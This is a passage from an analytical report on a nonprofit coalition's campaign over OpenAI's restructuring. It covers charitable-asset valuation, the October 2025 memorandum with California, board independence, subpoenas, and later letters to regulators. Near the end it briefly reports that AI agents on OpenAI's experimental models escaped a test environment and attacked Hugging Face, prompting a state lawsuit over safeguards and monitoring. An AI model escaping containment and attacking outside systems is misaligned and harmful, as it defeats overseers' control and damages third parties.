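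They also did not rule out having the same people on both boards, in which case the nonprofit's directors could remove the PBC's directors only by removing themselves.

OpenAI defended the restructuring as a financial necessity. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them ordinary equity. Obsolete's article said this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in its October 2024 round. Both can be true, since some investors may stay out of a popular round. OpenAI's stronger evidence is that the investors who did put in money made their investment conditional on a restructuring.

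### The health precedents, the charitable assets and the 2019 transfer

OpenAI dismissed the comparison with the health insurers in a footnote. Its lawyers argued that the analogy failed because no conversion was planned, and that the 1990s cases had relied on statutes that cover only health facilities. They were right that the statute they cited, section 5914 of the Corporations Code, does not cover OpenAI. But the Health Net conversion had produced a foundation before the legislature passed that law, so the law cannot explain the outcome. The lawyers could have better distinguished the cases by noting that the state's negotiator had regulated Blue Cross's business, while Bonta did not regulate OpenAI's.

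The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's charitable assets were "principally" its equity stakes in the capped-profit company. In 2019 the nonprofit had handed over "certain assets" in return for a capped stake, in addition to its claim to profits above everyone's caps. They said the capped stake represented fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested.

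If that valuation was sound, it is a strong answer to the charge that OpenAI diverted the assets it held in 2019. But the lawyers named no valuer and gave no figure, so the public could not check the appraisal, though Bonta could demand it. It is also hard to say what a sound appraisal would have looked like, because nobody knew in 2019 what the successors to GPT-2 would earn. Even an honest valuer could have set a price that later looked far too low.

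The lawyers also claimed that the coalition "do not (and could not) contend" that anyone had diverted the equity stakes. This claim is overstated. The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners had no proof of diversion, but they had complained that later deals "diluted the nonprofit share" and questioned whether OpenAI negotiated them at arm's length.

OpenAI's description of the charitable assets did not include control. This fits its position that nobody was buying control, so nobody needed to price it. But the nonprofit must still use any power it keeps for its charitable purpose, and directors can fail in that duty by never using it. The coalition made this kind of complaint about November 2023, and OpenAI replied that it had since added independent directors, a stricter conflict of interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

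OpenAI's lawyers argued that three of the court cases the coalition cited had different facts. One involved fraudulent telemarketing, and the other two involved charities that allegedly gave assets to their own members. None resembles OpenAI's situation, but the coalition had cited them mainly for the general rule that a charity's assets are held in trust, which does not depend on those facts. The petition does have a gap, because the coalition cited no case in which a court found a breach after a charity had received fair value.

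The coalition also wrote that OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer to the Attorney General under section 5913 of the Corporations Code. OpenAI replied that it had reported the change, and cited an annual registration filing dated November 30, 2020.

That filing could not have satisfied the rule the coalition cited, because it came more than 20 months after OpenAI announced its new structure in March 2019. The rule, *Corporations Code section 5913* (Public.Law), requires a corporation to notify the Attorney General in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the disposal is in the usual course of its activities or the Attorney General waives the requirement.

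It is less clear that the rule applied. Section 5913 is in the part of the code that governs charities formed in California, and the coalition did not explain why it would bind a Delaware charity like OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the "certain assets" it moved were not substantially all of its assets, although they included its staff and most of its operations. The filing shows only that OpenAI told the state afterward, and the coalition did not establish that the law required more.

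### Private benefit, Musk and the relief sought

OpenAI denied that returns to employees and investors amounted to private inurement. Its lawyers argued that charities often work through for-profit companies, and cited the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes the Firefox browser and has had commercial deals with Google and Yahoo.

The coalition had never denied that a charity may control a profitable business, which is what the Mozilla example shows. The example helps little with the disputed point, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation. Google and Yahoo were business partners with no claim on Mozilla's profits, whereas OpenAI's investors and employees had claims on OpenAI's profits, potentially worth many billions of dollars. OpenAI could have relied more on the tax cases the coalition itself cited, because they depended on whether the charity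 kept control, and after May 5 OpenAI could say that its nonprofit would.

The lawyers were especially angry about the suggestion that employees had backed Altman in November 2023 to protect their financial stakes, writing that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". But a former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that staff were about to sell shares in a company-arranged sale and that people had "millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also said many who signed distrusted Altman but thought the company would collapse if they didn't sign. This is a single anonymous account of mixed motives, but it is more evidence than the coalition had offered in its petition.

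OpenAI's lawyers also linked the petition to Musk, naming him nearly twenty times in their letter and writing that the coalition's positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Around the same time, OpenAI emailed coalition members proposing a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals". Aguilar forwarded both documents to Obsolete and complained that OpenAI was implying the coalition worked with Musk. The lawyers offered no evidence that it did. But the coalition had made the link easier to draw by using Musk's bid as the minimum value of the charitable assets.

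Finally, OpenAI argued that the coalition's demands no longer applied, because nobody was planning the restructuring it wanted Bonta to stop, and control did not need to be valued if it was not being sold. This argument counts against an injunction to the extent that the coalition sought one to prevent the loss of nonprofit control, and it removes much of the reason for a control premium.

OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit's board would stay in charge did not settle the coalition's other concerns. The nonprofit was still going to exchange its claim on all profits above the caps for a fixed number of shares, and somebody had to decide whether the price was fair. The coalition wanted independent charities because it believed insiders had captured the nonprofit's board, so keeping that board in charge did not address the demand. Bonta and Jennings also considered the matter open. *Too Much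 Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reported that they wrote to OpenAI's board in September that its recapitalization plan "is subject to review".

### The coalition's reply

The coalition met with Bonta in May and sent him another letter in June urging him to investigate the nonprofit's structure, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Two of its leaders, Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who runs TechEquity, a signatory of the January letter, also wrote a commentary for the news site CalMatters. In it, they questioned OpenAI's deal to buy io, a hardware start-up, for nearly $6.5 billion, which came days after OpenAI promised to remain a nonprofit. A company under nonprofit control may buy other companies, so the purchase does not prove that OpenAI had neglected its mission. It is a fair example, though, of a decision where the public could not see what the nonprofit's board had done.

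By the summer, the coalition's case centered on the nonprofit's independence. The coalition wanted to know who really controlled the charitable assets, and it considered a promise of nonprofit control inadequate without an answer. Benson Varghese, a Texas lawyer whom Nonprofit Quarterly interviewed, said that when the same people lead the charity and the company, "it becomes hard to tell whose interests are being served". OpenAI had told Bonta that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent. That meant they did not work for the company, but it left open whether they would also sit on its board.

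The coalition also changed its demands, now asking Bonta to have the nonprofit's assets "unrelated to its commercial operations" valued and moved to a separate nonprofit. That nonprofit's board would be chosen through a transparent process and would have authority to monitor OpenAI's business and enforce oversight. In April the coalition had not said whether its new charities would have any power over the company. Asking for that power brought it closer to the former employees' view that money alone was not enough. But a nonprofit that received only noncommercial assets would not get the shares or appointment rights that owners normally use to discipline a company, so its authority would have to come from a contract or a court order.

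On August 4 the coalition, newly named EyesOnOpenAI and representing more than 60 organizations, published an open letter to OpenAI. It did so with The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and the people who had led the drafting of Not for Private Gain, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-led advocacy group Encode. More than 100 people and organizations signed the letter, according to Encode (2025). The signatories included Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, and nine former OpenAI employees.

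They asked the company seven questions, including whether it would keep its legal duty to put the mission first, whether the nonprofit would lose power, and whether the nonprofit's directors had financial conflicts of interest. The other four concerned the profit caps, the commercial use of AGI, OpenAI's commitment to its charter, and the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its subsidiary.

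These questions were more relevant to the May plan than the April petition was, because they were about what "control" would mean in practice. OpenAI could have answered most of them by publishing a few documents. None was about the value of the charitable assets, the issue with which the coalition had begun its campaign, although the question about caps was indirectly related.

### The subpoenas

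NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it as part of its legal fight with Musk. The San Francisco Foundation, a coalition member, was one of them, according to TIME. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk, but Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, said the move "sure looks like" an attempt to intimidate critics.

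Calvin also received a subpoena. In an account quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, he said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency at large AI companies. He also said Musk had no involvement with Encode.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask its critics about Musk, who was suing to stop the same restructuring they opposed. That could justify asking whether Musk had funded them or been in contact with them. OpenAI's demand for everything Calvin had written privately about a state bill was much broader, and it is the best support for the critics' account. But that demand concerned Encode, and OpenAI may have asked the San Francisco Foundation for less.

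## The October 2025 agreement and the coalition's demands since

On October 27, 2025, Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum of understanding, and the next day OpenAI announced that it had completed its restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the business, now called OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware's Attorney General cleared the plan on similar terms. The memorandum strengthened oversight of the company, but it left the charitable assets with the nonprofit and did not set a value for them.

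### The terms of the memorandum

The nonprofit controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the nonprofit holds those shares, it keeps the powers over the PBC's directors and major decisions that OpenAI had described to Bonta in May.

The safety terms go further than OpenAI's offer in May. On safety and security issues, the PBC's certificate of incorporation now requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director deciding whether to delay a dangerous model must disregard the cost to investors, but may consider investors when setting the model's price. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", so it is unclear how many decisions the rule covers.

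The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract with the PBC was to give it an "effective approval right" over safety matters. The committee's chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings.

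There is some evidence that the committee uses these powers. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data, according to a September review of OpenAI's compliance by Not For Private Gain (2026). But the group found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any dedicated staff.

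The coalition's main worry was that the same people would run both the charity and the company. The memorandum required that, within a year, one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board, and everyone else could sit on both. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. But he has no veto under the memorandum, so he would have to go to court to block it.

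### What Bonta secured and what the coalition had demanded

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta claimed three results: charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, OpenAI would prioritize safety, and the company would "remain right here in California".

The safety claim has the most support in the text. The claim about charitable assets rests largely on clauses that restate duties the nonprofit's directors already had. The California commitment is weaker than Bonta made it sound, because it is subject to the mission and to the directors' duties under Delaware law. OpenAI could leave, with notice, if its boards decided those duties required it.

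| The coalition's demand in April 2025 | The result |
|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring until OpenAI resolves all concerns | Bonta did not object, and the restructuring went ahead. OpenAI had already dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. |
| Full accounting of the charitable assets | Bonta's office reviewed documents from OpenAI, but the memorandum includes no accounting. The PBC must publish yearly reports on its progress toward the mission. |
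| Independent valuation, with a minimum of $97.4 billion | Bonta relied on OpenAI's statement that the deal was financially fair. The nonprofit received shares worth about $130 billion. |
| A value for the nonprofit's control | The memorandum sets no price, and the nonprofit kept control. |
| Transfer of the assets to independent charities | The assets stayed with OpenAI's nonprofit, which had to have a second director who was not on the PBC's board. |

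### The value of the nonprofit's stake

The nonprofit received about 26 percent of OpenAI's public benefit corporation, a stake worth $130 billion according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). That implies the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

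The stake has since grown to over $180 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, following a funding round in February 2026. That round valued the company at $730 billion, according to Blockspace's *OpenAI secures $110 billion funding round at $730 billion valuation*. OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion more at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that the new round was not complete.

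| | Company's value | Nonprofit's stake | Multiple of $97.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $130 billion | 1.3 |
| February 2026 | $730 billion | over $180 billion | over 1.8 |
| December 2026 (target only) | $1.25 trillion | up to $325 billion | up to 3.3 |

The last row assumes that the nonprofit still owns 26 percent, although issuing new shares to investors normally dilutes existing owners.

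By May 2026 the coalition was saying that the nonprofit's assets were worth at least $180 billion. It did not explain the figure, but OpenAI's estimate is the same, and a 26 percent stake in a company valued at $730 billion would be worth about $190 billion. The $180 billion covers only the nonprofit's stake, whereas the figures in the coalition's 2025 publicity were for the whole company.

In dollars, the stake was well above the coalition's minimum of $97.4 billion, but it was below that minimum as a share of the company. The minimum equaled 32 percent of OpenAI's value in March 2025, and 32 percent of its later $500 billion valuation would be about $160 billion.

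But the coalition meant its minimum to cover control as well as the claim on profits, and the nonprofit kept control. Subtracting Public Citizen's control premium from the minimum leaves only about 2 to 12 percent of OpenAI's value for the claim on profits, so by that measure the nonprofit did much better than the minimum.

That does not prove the price was fair, because the minimum was probably too low. If OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, the claim on profits above the caps could have been worth far more than 26 percent of the company.

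Neither state published an independent valuation with its decision. Bonta agreed not to object "in reliance on" OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings did more to get outside advice. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser and made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her three priorities. But the announcement gives no figure and does not report what Moelis concluded.

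Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value. They may be right, but Moelis could have confirmed it privately for Delaware, and the public has no way to check whether it did.

### The coalition's reaction

The coalition initially commended Bonta for listening and for showing a commitment to addressing conflicts of interest, but it still had concerns about the nonprofit's independence and the valuation, according to the San Francisco Foundation. The coalition's leaders were harsher in interviews with CalMatters. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and feared that other start-ups would copy the structure to avoid taxes. Aguilar said nothing meaningful had changed about the company's influence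 over the nonprofit.

Aguilar was right that the boards still overlapped almost entirely, but the complaint left out the new safety rule. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) gave the two attorneys general more credit. The group still thought the result went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but considered it "a substantial improvement" on the original plan. The group had more reason than the coalition to be pleased, since the nonprofit had kept control.

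Aguilar later asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares rather than cash for grants. In March 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was less than 1 percent of its assets. A private foundation would have to spend about 5 percent.

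### The letters to Bonta in May 2026

On May 6, 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. EyesOnOpenAI (2026) argued that the trial had produced evidence of poor accounting for the nonprofit's assets and of leaders who judged OpenAI's structure by what they stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it said raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

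The coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and to make sure the nonprofit received everything it was owed. It also asked him to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance, and its compliance with the memorandum, adequately protected against conflicts of interest. It no longer asked him to move the assets to other charities, though that remained its stated goal.

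Bonta's promise in the memorandum not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts, and he reserved all his rights. Aguilar said the evidence increasingly suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts. If it had, Bonta could argue that his promise no longer bound him. But the coalition's public summary of the letter identified no specific fact that OpenAI had hidden from him. Microsoft's influence over the board was already a theme of the April 2025 petition, so Bonta knew of that concern before he signed.

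The trial ended soon afterward. The jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, Lia Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. That decision was about timing and did not settle whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the coalition's claims.

A week after the verdict, the coalition sent Bonta another letter, this time about OpenAI's contract to buy computing infrastructure from the chip company Cerebras Systems. The contract was worth about $20 billion, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that appeared in October 2026. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, board member Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever had investments in Cerebras. The coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and asked Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to produce documents and find out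 whether it had withheld details from his office.

The conflict of interest is real, because executives who own part of a supplier gain when their company buys from it. Whether the contract was improper depends on who approved it, what they knew and whether the price was reasonable. The coalition's letter left those facts for Bonta to establish. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum, so the claim that it withheld details from Bonta can be true only if the deal was already under consideration in October.

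The coalition relied on section 5233 of the Corporations Code, which sets rules for approving a charity's self-dealing transactions. That section, like the notice rule the coalition had cited in 2025, may not bind a Delaware charity. It also covers transactions by the charity itself, and the buyer here seems to have been the company. Bonta could still examine the contract under his general power to supervise charities, particularly since Altman and D'Angelo sat on the nonprofit's board.

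Cerebras was one of several such cases. Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, which was discussing power sales to OpenAI. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings.

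### The letter to the SEC

By then, OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), according to Gizmodo's *We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it*. The coalition also wrote to the SEC. In July, Aguilar and Bracy argued that the agency should pause the IPO, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its governance.

They now focused on investors. They pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its 26 percent stake and still control the board through its Class N shares. Investors would then own shares in a company whose controlling shareholder had a legal duty to its mission and no financial interest in the share price. They also warned that a court or regulator might one day order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the nonprofit.

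These are reasonable things to tell investors, but the SEC is a poor substitute for Bonta. It can make OpenAI disclose a risk of undervaluation, but it does not decide what a charity is owed. Aguilar and Bracy also wrote that Bonta's approval depended on the nonprofit operating under California charitable trust law. The memorandum gives this claim less support, since it cites Bonta's powers under California law but defines the directors' duties by Delaware law.

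The coalition has more time than it expected. By September, Altman had said there would be no IPO in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI now expects the IPO in the first half of 2027.

### The report card and Paul Christiano's appointment

The October report card, published a year after the memorandum, almost certainly came from EyesOnOpenAI. It refers to "a May 2026 letter to AG Bonta" as its writers' own, and the line it quotes from that letter closely matches the coalition's May press release.

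They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. On September 9, OpenAI had appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. He and Kolter were then the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who did not also sit on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who joined in July, serve on both.

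The coalition said OpenAI had acted "at the last minute", which is unfair because OpenAI still had about seven weeks left. The coalition's argument about the number of directors is stronger, because nine directors with duties to both organizations can easily outvote two. Christiano's appointment is still OpenAI's most substantial answer to the complaint about independence, and his background suits the nonprofit's safety role.

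Whether the appointment met California's terms is also debatable. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025 would leave the PBC's board, but Christiano was a newcomer. Delaware's version requires only that two directors not be on the PBC's board, and OpenAI now meets that requirement. The coalition did not raise this point and accepted that OpenAI had complied.

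The report card is harsher on safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and of dissolving four safety teams over about two years. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring and rated that commitment as met. The group was more troubled by Taylor's trial testimony that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That testimony appears to conflict with the memorandum, which gives a committee of the nonprofit the power to stop the PBC from releasing a model.

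### Bonta's response and the November 2026 lawsuit

In reply to a public records request, Bonta's office confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, the closest thing to an answer from him that the coalition has reported. Aguilar and Bracy disclosed the reply on July 22, 2026, without saying what the investigation covered. The investigation probably began before the event that has since dominated the state's dealings with OpenAI, which the company disclosed only on July 21.

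In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC, alleging that they had misled the public about their safeguards and tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring.

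The suit does not appear to take up the coalition's case. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and its opening paragraphs mention neither the memorandum nor the charitable trust. The facts could still matter under the memorandum, which bars the PBC's directors from considering profit in safety decisions, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. Any penalty the Foundation had to pay would come out of the charitable assets, which would be awkward for the coalition.
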